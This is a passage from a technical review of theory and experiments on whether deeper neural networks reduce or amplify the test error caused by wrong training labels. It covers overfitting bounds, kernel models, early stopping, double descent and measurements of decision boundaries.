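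The bumps must be sharp enough to avoid every other training example. With a million examples, a density of at most 1 and 95% confidence, ℓ is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The strips around 100 corrupted examples then contain less than one input in a hundred billion. A network with the gadget therefore fits 100 wrong labels with almost no increase in clean error, whether it has few layers or many. Harmless memorisation does not require depth if the network is wide enough and its weights can be enormous. However, the proof uses the gadget only to show that enough fitting networks exist, and the randomly drawn network need not contain any such bumps.

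### What more layers do to the bound

This example uses a large network of width W = 60, a small one of width w = 5, two classes, 100 corrupted labels and a million training examples. The table omits the constant and the logarithm.

| Depth D | Corrupted examples per layer | W must exceed w by more than | Clean term wWD/n | Corruption term Wm/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 46 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
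| 20 | 5 | 26 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 2 | 14 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.006 |

At fixed width, adding layers does not change the corruption term but increases the clean term in proportion to D. It also reduces the extra width that the gadget takes up, which is proportional to m/D apart from fixed overheads. If we hold the number of weights fixed, making the network four times as deep halves its width, which halves the corruption term and doubles the clean term.

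The theorem does not show that depth reduces the harm from wrong labels, or even that depth doesn't increase it.

Wm/n is the difference between two upper bounds on error, so it does not measure excess error. If the network would have made almost no errors with clean labels, the excess could be as large as the whole bound, which grows with D. We also cannot rank depths by comparing their bounds. In the table, the total at 100 layers is four times the total at 10, but the deeper network could still have a lower actual error.

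The formula's constant also absorbs part of the effect of corruption. With two classes, even one wrong label makes the gadget use at least ten units in every layer. In the example, this raises u from 5 to 15, so the main quantity in the proof, uWD, triples at every depth. Only the effect of further wrong labels does not include the factor D.

The bound is also far from tight. To make the bumps sharp enough, the theorem requires weights that can be as large as about 10¹⁴ in this example (for scores between −1/2 and 1/2), so log q is at least 33. Multiplying by 33 gives an error bound of about 30% at 10 layers and more than 100% at 100 layers, before including the unspecified constant. The corruption term is the share of wrong labels, m/n, times W × log q. At width 60, each percentage point of wrong labels therefore raises the bound by about 2,000 percentage points, compared with an increase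 in error of roughly one percentage point in the experiments by Mallinar and colleagues. The bound is informative only if wrong labels are very rare, here fewer than about 500 in a million.

For a constant share ε of wrong labels, Madhow and Wang let the depth grow in proportion to the number of examples, so that each layer still has only a few examples to memorise. Their error bound is of order Wε, up to logarithmic factors, which resembles tempered overfitting. But the bound holds at a particular sample size, and it eventually increases with more data because of the logarithm.

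The learning rule is also unrealistic, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge. Nobody can sample uniformly from the fitting weights of a large network, and they cite work in which gradient methods outperform such sampling. They extend the theorem to a sampling rule that favors fitting networks with low training loss, which is somewhat closer to practice, but D plays the same role in the bound.

### Binary networks, where the limit is exact

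An earlier theorem, from *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024), reaches a sharper conclusion for much more restricted networks. Their weights are 0 or 1, and their units output 0 or 1 depending on whether their input exceeds a threshold. The inputs are lists of binary features. A fixed "teacher" network determines the true labels, and each label flips with probability ε, which is below one half. The theorem covers two learning rules, one that chooses the smallest network of a given depth that fits every label and one that draws a fitting network at random.

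If the flips are independent of the inputs, the clean test error of both approaches ε as the data grow. With 10% of labels flipped, the network eventually misclassifies 10% of new inputs. Without flips its error would approach zero, so the ratio of excess error to the share of wrong labels is 1. The theorem includes a matching lower bound, which Madhow and Wang do not have. The theorem holds for every fixed depth of at least 16 layers, or at least two layers more than the teacher if the teacher has more than 14. For these networks, adding layers beyond the minimum therefore neither reduces nor amplifies the effect of random flips in the limit of infinite data.

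The proof counts bits. Recording which of N labels were flipped takes about N × H(ε) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). For 50,000 labels and a 10% flip rate, that is about 23,000 bits. Harel and colleagues construct a 14-layer network that stores the flips using little more than one binary weight per bit. Two more layers combine it with the teacher and reverse the teacher's answer wherever a label was flipped, which is why the result requires at least 16 layers. The smallest network that fits the labels can be no larger than this combined network. Any network that fits the labels must also contain an amount of information about them that depends on its test error. Together, these two constraints leave only one possible value for the test error in the limit.

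This helps explain why these networks do worse than a network with sharp bumps. Placing a bump around one of 50,000 examples with a precision of 1/n² takes about 31 bits. The smallest binary network uses fewer than 5 bits per flipped label, which is probably too few to correct each example without getting some other inputs wrong.

The guarantee is weaker if the flips depend on the inputs. Harel and colleagues bound the error against the noisy labels by 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), or about 28% at a flip rate of 10%. Since 10% of those labels are wrong, the clean error could be as high as 38%. There is no lower bound in this case, so depth might affect the error in a way the theorem does not capture.

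The assumptions about dimension are milder than most in this field. The number of examples must grow faster than d₀² log d₀, where d₀ is the number of input features, but stay small enough that the same input rarely appears twice. For 100 evenly distributed binary features, that means well above 66,000 examples and well below 10¹⁵.

However, the convergence can be extremely slow. For random networks, the gap between the actual error and its limit is at most of order √(units × log(width) / N). Extra layers add units, so the guarantee loosens with depth at a given N. Each layer must also have more than about N^(3/4) units. With 16 layers of that width, the expression under the root drops below 1 only at around 30 billion examples, even if we set the unknown constants to 1. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how depth matters on a dataset of ordinary size. Harel and colleagues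 note that a deeper network could need less width, as in the memorisation gadget.

### Deep linear networks and fixed features

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no ReLU between them. Multiplying the weight matrices gives a single linear function, so extra layers do not let the network represent any new functions. They can still change which function gradient descent finds, so researchers can use these networks to study how depth affects training while the set of available functions stays the same.

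*Deep Linear Networks Can Benignly Overfit When Shallow Ones Do* (Chatterji and Long, 2022) studies deep linear networks that predict a number from more features than there are training examples. The networks train by gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, until they fit all the noisy labels. The error caused by label noise is then the same as for the smallest-norm linear function that fits the data, whatever the number of layers, so depth neither reduces nor amplifies it.

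This happens because each gradient step adds only multiples of the training inputs to the first layer's weights. Those weights therefore keep their starting values in input directions where every training example has a zero component. In all other directions, fitting every label completely determines the network's overall function, so changing a label changes that part of the function by exactly the same amount at every depth. The part in the first set of directions can depend on depth because the later layers rescale it, but it becomes small if the first layer starts close to zero.

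Whether the noise is harmless then depends on the data. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) gives conditions under which a linear classifier's error still approaches the lowest achievable when each label flips with a fixed probability below one half. The classifier is the one that separates the training examples with the widest possible gap, which gradient descent on the usual logistic loss converges to. Each input is a class average plus random variation, and the main condition is that the variations of different examples are almost at right angles to one another. The classifier can then fit one wrong label without much affecting its scores on other inputs.

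If the features vary independently with equal variance and finite fourth moments, the near-right-angle condition holds once the number of features exceeds a constant times the square of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is a million features times the constant. CIFAR-10 has far fewer features than training images, so it falls far short of this range. In theory, independence from depth is exact in the linear case, but the guarantee that the noise does no harm requires data unlike ordinary images.

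The argument about the first layer does not apply to ReLU networks, because their decision boundaries can be nonlinear and their hidden layers can learn features. Chatterji and Long saw similar behaviour in simulations with ReLU networks, but the results were less clear-cut.

In *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (2023), Zhu, Liu and colleagues study deep ReLU networks whose weights barely move during training, so that their features stay almost fixed. They prove that if the classes are well separated, such networks can fit nearly all the training labels and still reach the lowest achievable classification error. This holds at every depth the theorem covers, so the result gives no reason to prefer a deep network over a shallow one. Depth could still make a difference at finite sample sizes, and the kernel limits in the previous section show that fixed features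 can behave very differently as layers are added.

### Smooth functions in a fixed dimension

Most guarantees of benign overfitting let the number of features grow with the number of examples. In practice, collecting more images does not change the number of pixels in each one. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of smooth functions cannot overfit benignly when the number of features is fixed.

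They measure smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function with the size of its derivatives up to order k. Here p sets how heavily the norm weights large values, and d is the number of input features (in this theorem only). Consider any function that fits all the noisy labels and whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible. If k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, then with high probability its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable by at least

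C × γ^(−pd/(kp−d)),

where C does not depend on the number of examples. The theorem covers squared error and similar losses for predicting numbers.

The proof shows that many noisy training points are well separated from the others. A function with a limited norm cannot return to the correct value right next to such a point, so it stays wrong over a small neighbourhood. As with the nearest-neighbour rule, more data makes these neighbourhoods smaller but more numerous, so the total harm does not vanish. "Harmful" here includes tempered overfitting, so this result is compatible with the error of ε that Harel and colleagues found. Karhadkar and colleagues also cite a result that overfitting in two-layer networks is tempered with a single input feature and benign when the number of features exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples. Depth is fixed in that result, so the difference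 comes from dimension alone.

The bumps in the memorisation gadget avoid the theorem's guarantee of harm because they are so steep. Their width shrinks like 1/n², much faster than the distance between neighbouring examples, which pushes the norm far above the minimum. The lower bound on harm falls quickly as a function gets rougher. With three input features, p = 2 and k = 2, the bound scales as γ⁻⁶, so doubling γ divides it by 64.

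The theorem is not specific to networks and does not involve depth. It would apply to a deep network only if the network's function had a norm close to the minimum. It cannot apply to ReLU networks when k is 2 or more, because their functions have kinks and so lack the second derivatives it requires. The case k = 1, with p between d and 1.5d, could include ReLU networks whose output falls to zero away from the data, but someone would still have to show that training keeps their norm low.

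If deeper trained networks fit wrong labels with steeper spikes, their γ would be larger and this lower bound on harm would be weaker. The actual harm might not be smaller, though, because a rough function can also be wrong far from any mislabelled example.

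## Experiments that change depth under random label noise

Depth changes a network's test error even without corrupted labels, so an experiment with noisy labels needs a clean baseline at every depth. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) measured such a baseline for ResNets, image networks that add each block's input to its output. They trained networks of 10 to 100 layers for 500 passes (epochs) over 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with no added label noise. As depth increased, test loss first fell and then rose. The rise occurred in networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly, and it appeared with 64, 32 and 16 channels in the first stage. With 8 channels, test loss levelled off, but those networks had not fully fitted the data even at large depths.

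The deeper networks also had more weights, because Nichani and colleagues held width fixed. Beyond 34 layers, they added every new block to the third of four stages. In the 64-channel version, each of these blocks has about 1.2 million weights, so the 100-layer network has about 39 million more than the 34-layer one. Nichani and colleagues attribute the rise in test loss to this extra capacity, and they found a similar rise when they enlarged the filters without adding layers. But widening a network also adds capacity, yet it lowered test error, so parameter count alone cannot be the cause.

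If a network trained on noisy labels gets worse between 34 and 100 layers, some of that decline would have happened with clean labels too. The excess error, which is the error with noisy labels minus the error with clean labels, could still be flat or falling.

The best depth for clean labels can be far from the depth at which label noise adds the least error. Nichani and colleagues show why for the kernels of infinitely wide linear convolutional networks, which predict a number from p features and n examples. The expected error consists of the bias, which is the error that would remain with noiseless labels, and the variance, which is proportional to the variance σ² of the label noise and so is exactly the excess error in this setting. Depth affects both through a matrix that sets how much weight the kernel gives to different combinations of features. The bias falls as this matrix aligns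 with the true predictor, whereas the variance reaches its minimum, σ²n/(p − n − 1), when the matrix is proportional to the inverse of the data's covariance.

### Random labels on automobiles

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) followed networks of several depths as the networks fitted random labels. Early stopping means ending training before the network has fitted every label. The usual argument for it is that networks tend to fit wrong labels late in training, so test error should fall and then rise.

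The training set had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". The test set had 2,000 new cats and dogs. No rule predicts an automobile's label, so the share of training automobiles for which a network's prediction still differs from the assigned label shows how much it has left to memorise.

The researchers trained convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, a 16-layer ResNet and a 28-layer wide ResNet. In a comparison model, they trained only the output layer and left the convolutional weights at their random starting values. They adjusted the widths to give roughly 7,000, 70,000 or 700,000 trained parameters, about 1, 10 or 100 times the number of training images. The curves for the trained networks average about 30 runs of 1,500 epochs each, all on the same images.

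Test error eventually rose in the smaller or shallower networks and the model with frozen features as they fitted the automobiles. It hardly rose in the larger, deeper networks, which reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label. The pattern also held when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová halved the learning rate, used larger batches, removed momentum or switched to the Adam optimiser. In each case, with about 447 parameters per image, the four-layer network and the 16-layer ResNet ended training closer to their lowest test error than the two-layer network did.

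This is good evidence that depth can reduce late damage, but it doesn't show that depth reduces excess error. Late damage compares a network's final test error with its own error earlier in training on the same noisy labels, while excess error compares it with the error the network would have reached without the random labels. Suppose a deep network ends training at its lowest test error, 22%, and would have reached 15% without the random labels. It has no late damage but 7 points of excess error. A shallow network that reaches a low of 24%, ends at 27% and would have reached 23% without the random labels has 3 points of late damage but only 4 points of excess error. Measuring excess error would require training every depth without the random labels as well. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the share of random labels from 0 to 80%, but only for the 16-layer ResNet.

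Using automobiles may also make the noise easier to contain. A network that can recognise an automobile can fit its label without changing what it does with cats, and the test set contains no automobiles on which it could go wrong. In Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, a six-layer network lost only about half as much accuracy when the randomly labelled images came from another dataset, CIFAR-100, as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. Randomly labelled images of pure static did no noticeable harm. Khanal and Kanan (2021), in *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?*, randomised labels in nine of ten classes and found that accuracy on the tenth class barely changed. (That figure would not reveal images from the other nine classes that the network wrongly assigned to the tenth.)

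Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore ran a control in which the 1,400 random labels went to cats and dogs. About half of those labels were right by chance, so about 10% of the training labels were wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Their test error then rose less than that of the two-layer network or the model with frozen features, although it still rose visibly in some of the deeper architectures. The main result holds without the automobiles, but the separation is less clean.

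The clearest change in late damage is between two and four layers, but these networks also differ in design. The four- and six-layer networks standardise the outputs of each convolution (batch normalisation). The two-layer network does not, and it averages neighbouring pixels before its first convolution. Either difference could affect how a network fits random labels. A fairer comparison of depth comes from a separate experiment, which used a different loss function and randomly cropped and flipped images. Its five networks, the shallowest with four layers, had about 2.7 million parameters each. None of them got noticeably worse after fitting the random labels, though their final test errors differed.

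### A kernel model of late damage

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out exactly when late damage disappears for learning with a fixed kernel. In their model, the inputs are very high-dimensional random vectors, a linear boundary separates the two true classes, and a fraction ε of the training labels is random.

Write K(z) for the kernel value between two inputs whose angle has cosine z. Different random inputs are almost perpendicular, so their cosines are close to zero, and only the constant K(0) and the slope K′(0) matter when the kernel compares them. The constant turns out not to affect the errors. The slope lets examples share information about the true boundary. What remains of an input's similarity to itself, K(1) − K(0) − K′(0), is extra capacity that the predictor can use to fit one label without affecting other inputs. The behaviour depends on the ratio

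b = (K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)) / K′(0)

and on whether it lies above or below the threshold

b_c = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

If b is below b_c, the predictor must bend the shared boundary to fit the random labels, so test error eventually rises and early stopping helps. In one example that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot, the benefit is a few tenths of a percentage point. If b is above b_c, test error falls until the predictor has fitted every label, but a kernel with a stronger shared part would do better. At b = b_c, the fully trained predictor beats every kernel in the family at every stopping time, even though it fits all the random labels.

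Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't vary depth in this analysis. But one can calculate b for infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks from the layer-by-layer recursion for their kernel, and then find the noise level at which b equals b_c.

| Hidden layers | b | Share of random labels at which b = b_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 19% |
| 3 | 2.22 | 30% |

Early stopping helps only when the share of random labels exceeds the figure in the last column. With 20% random labels, as in the automobile experiment, the later stages of training would therefore harm a network with one hidden layer but not one with three.

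The best depth also increases with the noise. Of these three networks, the one with a single hidden layer has the lowest error when trained on clean labels, the one with two does best at 20% random labels, and the one with three does best at 30%. Donhauser and colleagues found a similar pattern in their kernel experiment on MNIST. The formulas imply that, for up to about 3% random labels, each additional hidden layer in the table reduces the excess error but raises the clean error. With a larger b, each wrong label has less effect on predictions for new inputs.

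In this model, depth reduces the effect of corrupted labels, but total error can still be higher in the deeper network. The model differs greatly from image classification because its inputs have no structure, its true boundary is straight, and its features never change during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say that their theory does not explain how trained networks come to behave like the best kernels. They also cite analyses of shallow networks that do learn features, in which fitting the noise always ends up hurting performance.

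### Earlier comparisons that disagree

Rolnick and colleagues concluded from the oldest of these experiments that larger architectures tend to tolerate more label noise. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. At that ratio on MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to about 40%. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels per correct one, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85%, and its accuracy fell more slowly as noise increased than that of convolutional networks with four and six layers.

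These networks could not interpolate, though, because most of the noisy examples were repeats of the correctly labelled images with new random labels. At a ratio of 100 to 1 with ten classes, each image appears about 11 times with the correct label and 10 times with each wrong one. A network that gives one answer per image cannot fit all of those labels, whatever its depth, and does best by giving the most frequent one. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can find a label that is only slightly more frequent than the others. A network that does so is closer to the ideal classifier of Oyen and colleagues than to one that memorises each wrong label. Rolnick and colleagues found on a small part of MNIST that using new images for the noisy labels gave almost the same accuracy, but they used a single convolutional network for this check and so did not test the effect of depth.

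The result also confounds depth with architecture. Moving from a perceptron to a convolutional network adds layers, but it also adds filters that detect the same pattern anywhere in the image, which would help on MNIST with or without label noise.

In a master's thesis, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, Gu (2024) found the opposite ranking. Gu trained five-layer convolutional networks and 18-layer ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10, giving each training image a random label with probability 0, 10% or 20%. Without added noise, the ResNets beat mid-sized convolutional networks. With added noise, large convolutional networks beat the ResNets by 5% in test accuracy and by more in test loss. If the ResNets also beat the large convolutional networks without added noise, then noise lowered the ResNets' accuracy by over five points more than it lowered the convolutional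 networks' accuracy, and the deeper architecture amplified the damage.

That would be a large effect, but depth is only one possible cause. With 64 channels in the first stage, the five-layer network has about 1.6 million weights and the ResNet about 11 million. The ResNet also has shortcut connections, and both networks trained for 200 epochs even though they fit data at different speeds. Gu's findings and those of Rolnick and colleagues could both be right for the networks they tested, because neither comparison isolates depth.

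### What else changes along with depth

Parameter count is the easiest of these factors to control, but at a fixed total a deeper network has to be narrower. In the smallest version of the automobile experiment, a 28-layer ResNet with about 7,000 parameters can have only about two channels in its first group of layers, assuming the usual doubling of width from group to group. It may do badly because so little information fits through those channels. Gu saw an extreme case on MNIST with small classifiers on top of a frozen random layer of 20 units. Deeper classifiers did better than wider ones with the same number of parameters, as long as their layers had enough units. With four layers of four units each, accuracy dropped to chance level, 10%. Gu added no label noise, but a noise study at a fixed parameter count would run into the same bottleneck.

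An experimenter can partly avoid this by using networks that are wide at every depth. In the automobile experiment, depth helped only in the larger networks. A small deep network and a large shallow one could both get worse late in training, so neither depth nor parameter count alone was enough to prevent the decline.

Residual connections let a block leave its input almost unchanged, so a ResNet with 28 layers may behave like a shallower network for many inputs. Adding 12 layers to a ResNet is therefore a different change from adding 12 layers to a plain network. ResNets usually also include batch normalisation, which changes the scale of the features and the effective size of training steps. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's four- and six-layer networks had no residual connections and still showed little late damage when they were large enough, so residual connections were not necessary for that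 result. Those networks did use batch normalisation, so its role remains unclear.

Training time can reverse a comparison between networks. Khanal and Kanan report that an 18-layer ResNet began to fit wrong labels in later epochs, while LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, did not. However, they trained the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and LeNet-5 on MNIST, and LeNet-5 used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and makes memorising harder. If two networks stop after the same number of epochs, one may have memorised the wrong labels while the other has fitted few of them. The second will probably look more robust, although it could do just as badly after longer training. Training both until they classify every training example as labelled removes part of this problem, but their scores may still differ in how far they are from the targets. In the automobile experiment, the squared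 error on the training set was still positive and slowly falling after 1,500 epochs, long after the larger deep networks had classified every automobile as labelled.

Early stopping can also change the apparent effect of depth. If a two-layer network's test error rises late in training while a six-layer network's stays flat, a researcher who reports the final epoch will find that depth helps. One who reports each network's best epoch may find no difference, because the two-layer network is measured before its error rises. Choosing the best epoch with clean test data also uses information that someone with only noisy labels wouldn't have. Both results are useful, but only the final-epoch result describes networks that have fitted all their wrong labels.

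### Whether the layers suit the task

Depth could help on one task and hurt on another, even in a perfectly controlled experiment. Mori and Ueda (2022) show this in *Interplay between depth of neural networks and locality of target functions*, using fully connected networks with a fixed number of parameters. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the network must predict a number computed from them. A "local" target is the product of a few fixed entries, such as x₁x₂. A "global" target adds up such products over all positions, so every entry matters equally.

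A network with d inputs, L hidden layers and h units per layer has about dh + (L − 1)h² parameters. Mori and Ueda held this number at one million for the nonlinear targets. With 500 inputs, a network with one hidden layer can then have 2,000 hidden units, while a network with five can have only about 441 per layer. They chose the learning rate separately for each network by cross-validation, which removes another possible source of bias.

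On local targets, networks with one hidden layer had much higher test error than deeper ones, and error tended to fall as depth increased. On global targets, the network with one hidden layer did much better than the deeper ones. The difference is unlikely to come from what the networks can represent, since both targets are simple. It seems to depend on whether the network has to find a few relevant entries among many irrelevant ones.

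Mori and Ueda then added random Gaussian noise to the training labels and measured error on noiseless test labels. At every noise level they tried, depth still helped on the local target and hurt on the global one. They normally trained until the squared error was below 0.0001, so the networks would have fitted the noise almost exactly. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing depth at a fixed parameter count with noisy labels.

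The ranking of networks by error doesn't show how depth affects the excess error caused by noise, because the ranking is the same without noise. A deeper network with lower error at every noise level might have a smaller excess, or it might only have a lower clean error. The noise also shifts every label by a random and often small amount, which is different from flipping a few labels.

The same experiments are a reason to be careful with the kernel calculation above, because they show that a kernel can get even the direction of the depth effect wrong. For the product of two entries, the kernel of an infinitely wide network predicts that error should rise with depth, but in the trained networks it fell. Mori and Ueda attribute the discrepancy to the learning rate. At low rates the networks behaved like their kernels, but the best rates were often high enough for the networks to learn features.

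Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, formally define the match between network and task. They split the network into modules and the true function into the same number of steps, and ask how many examples each module would need to learn its step. The largest of these numbers measures the mismatch. On this view, an extra layer helps if it makes some step easier to learn, and is useless or harmful otherwise. The network should also be less robust to wrong labels that follow a rule its architecture learns easily.

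In one of their tasks, Li and colleagues trained networks to find the largest number of links at any node of a graph. The network well matched to this task has one module that sums over each node's neighbours and another that takes the maximum, so its layers only have to learn very simple functions. Adding noise with a mean of 10 to every training label made the network's answers systematically wrong, but its hidden features still varied almost linearly with the true answer.

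Li and colleagues count this network as robust because they measure robustness by how well a simple linear model, trained on a small clean set, can predict the true labels from the network's hidden features. The network still did badly by the excess-error definition. The result fits the idea that wrong labels can leave a network's shared features intact while its final layers produce wrong answers, but it does not show that the original network's decision boundary is any better.

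### From 10% noise to a handful of flips

Almost all the noisy conditions in these experiments have random labels on at least 10% of the training examples, so wrong labels are often close to one another. If 10% of labels are wrong and a prediction depends mainly on the ten nearest examples, there is a 26% chance that at least two of the ten are wrong. With ten randomly placed wrong labels among 50,000, that chance is about two in a million. An experiment at 10% therefore measures the combined effect of clustered and isolated wrong labels, and depth may affect the two differently.

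Experiments at high noise do not rule out that a deep network does better than a shallow one at high noise but worse at low noise. As an invented example, suppose a share p of the labels is wrong. In the deep network, each wrong label spoils a small region by itself, which gives an excess error of 0.2p. The shallow network goes wrong only where at least two of three nearby labels are wrong, which gives an excess error of about 3p². At p = 10%, the deep network does better, with an excess of 2 percentage points against about 3. At p = 0.02%, the shallow network's excess is more than 300 times smaller than the deep network's.

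Repeating these experiments with fewer wrong labels would not easily show how depth changes their effect, because the few extra mistakes would probably be hard to distinguish from the predictions that change whenever the same network is retrained from different starting weights. A researcher would need very many paired runs at each depth, or would have to directly examine the inputs around each example with a flipped label.

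## Measurements of the boundary around mislabelled examples

Researchers can measure how a wrong label affects the decision boundary by running the network on many points near the mislabelled example and recording where the predicted class changes. Several groups have done this, but nearly all of them varied the network's width and kept the number of layers fixed. Their results are still relevant to depth because extra layers also add capacity, so deepening a network may take it through the same stages as widening it.

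### Double descent

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues showed that as deep networks get larger, their test error can fall, rise to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then fall again. According to the summary in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), the pattern was strong when some training labels were wrong, and more label noise made the peak higher.

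Nikolaou reports results for a simple network with one hidden layer of random, fixed ReLU units and a trained output layer. With 512 training examples and 20% label noise, the error above the best achievable was 0.034 with 64 units, 0.33 with 528 units and 0.099 with 4,096. The 4,096-unit network did much better than the 528-unit network, which was at the threshold, but the 64-unit network, which could not fit all the wrong labels, did best.

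In a model like this one, the peak occurs because fitting wrong labels there requires very large weights. Training must find output weights that make the weighted sums match the labels. With about as many units as examples, only one set of weights fits, and some combination of units barely varies across the training set. If that combination varies by 0.01 and must move the output by 1 to fit a wrong label, its weight must be 100. Any new input on which the combination varies more will then get a very wrong score. With many more units than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit, and the smallest one spreads the correction over many units, each contributing a little.

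*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) extends this explanation to trained networks. The term that diverges at the threshold is multiplied by a factor that grows with the label noise, and a suitable penalty on large weights prevents the divergence. In Nikolaou's experiment, a small penalty of this type removed the peak.

For squared error, the same analysis puts the threshold at about Kn parameters, where K is the number of outputs and n is the number of examples. The formula does not include depth, so adding layers at fixed width should move a network across the threshold much as widening it does. But the threshold also depends on the training procedure and the labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers and found that stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger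 networks. Gu found that label noise had the same effect on CIFAR-10.

Gu's finding complicates any measurement of excess error. A network that fits clean labels comfortably can be only just large enough to fit noisy ones, and its excess error will then be unusually high. The threshold can therefore confound a comparison across depths even when every network compared fits clean labels comfortably.

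### Counting regions on a plane

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues mapped decision boundaries around the peak in test error in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They treated three training images as points, with pixel values as coordinates, and took the plane through them. Every point on this plane is a blend of the three images. They had the network classify a dense grid of these blends, then counted the connected regions that shared a predicted class. A high count means that the predicted class changes often across the plane, which researchers call fragmentation. They found that fragmentation was highest near the interpolation threshold, fell again in wider networks, and closely followed test error.

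Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024). They trained networks with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with between 4 and 64 channels in the first layer, and gave 10% of the training images a wrong label. For each network, they averaged the region count over the same 500 planes, classifying 2,500 points on each. The count again peaked near the threshold and then fell. Networks trained on the partly corrupted labels divided the planes into more regions than those trained on the original labels.

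Roughly 27% of these planes contain at least one mislabelled example, because the three images on each plane share a training label and about one in ten images with a given label is mislabelled. The average count combines these planes with the rest, so it mostly describes the boundary in general.

The number of regions can also fall as the harm from a wrong label grows. Suppose a plane through input space contains two images of cats and one of a dog that somebody labelled "cat". If the network fits the wrong label only close to the dog image, the plane contains a small "cat" region surrounded by "dog", which adds to the count. If this region grows until it joins the main "cat" region, the count falls even though the wrong label now affects a larger area.

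Mouton and colleagues therefore also measured area, the share of the plane covered by regions that contain none of the three images. They tested both measures on a public collection of trained networks, where the task is to rank networks by the gap between training and test performance. On the held-out part of the benchmark, the area measure scored 25.9 on average and the region count 17.0, so the area of these regions ranked the networks better than their number did.

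When Mouton and colleagues drew the planes through the outputs of a hidden layer instead of through the images, fragmentation decreased gradually from early layers to late ones. This does not imply that a network with more layers has a less fragmented input space, because the comparison is between positions inside one network. A plane drawn at a late layer passes through only the few layers that remain, which can fold it less. They also cite a finding that untrained ReLU networks favour smooth functions whatever their depth or width, and they found very little fragmentation before training, so any effect of depth on fragmentation probably arises during training.

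### Boundaries that move between training runs

Retraining a network from different random starting weights also changes its boundary. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, defined a boundary's variability as the probability that two such training runs predict different classes for a random input. They estimated it for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by training each network ten times and comparing predictions on 100,000 generated images. Variability rose with label noise, fell with more training data, and was higher in networks with higher test error.

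The link with test error is partly arithmetic. When two runs disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong, so if they disagree on 6% of inputs, their average error is at least 3%.

The decision boundary of a 28-layer wide ResNet varied less than those of an 18-layer ResNet and the 16-layer VGG, an older network without shortcut connections. The 28-layer network was also much wider than the other two, so this comparison doesn't show that depth caused the difference.

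This variability between training runs hides the effect of a handful of wrong labels. If two networks trained on clean labels disagree on 5% of 10,000 test images, a network trained with ten wrong labels and one trained without them would disagree on about 500 images even if the wrong labels had no effect. Researchers have to measure this baseline separately at each depth. Otherwise, deeper networks could look more sensitive to wrong labels only because their boundaries vary more between runs.

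### Larger volumes around wrong labels

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) examines mislabelled examples most directly. It tests a common explanation of why large networks can fit noise and still predict well. In polynomial regression, a curve of very high degree can pass through a noisy point with a sharp spike and return almost immediately to the true curve. If large networks did the same, each wrong label would distort predictions only in a tiny region around its example.

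They trained networks with four convolutional layers and one output layer on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, at every width from 1 to 64 channels in the first layer. Training lasted 4,000 epochs, without weight decay, batch normalisation or data augmentation, any of which might have smoothed the function by itself. The networks first fitted every label at a width of 15. From the layer sizes, that is about 87,000 parameters, while the widest network has about 1.56 million. (The Kn formula gives 500,000 for CIFAR-10, but these networks did not train on squared error, and classification only requires the right score to be highest.)

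Gamba and colleagues then moved away from each training image in small steps. Each colour channel of an image is a sum of 32 simple patterns, which can be ordered by strength. Removing some of the weakest patterns gives a slightly degraded copy of the image, and removing more degrades it further. The researchers connected these copies into paths starting at the training image and averaged several quantities along them. One was the share of points where the network still predicted the image's training label. Another was the steepness of the loss, meaning how quickly the network's penalty for missing that label changes as the input moves.

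Steepness peaked at the interpolation threshold, and the associated peak in the loss was much more pronounced around wrong labels than around correct ones. Networks at the threshold therefore fit noise sharply, much as the spike explanation predicts. Past the threshold, the loss became flatter around both kinds of example, and the share of degraded copies given the training label kept rising with width. The widest networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a large volume around each mislabelled image.

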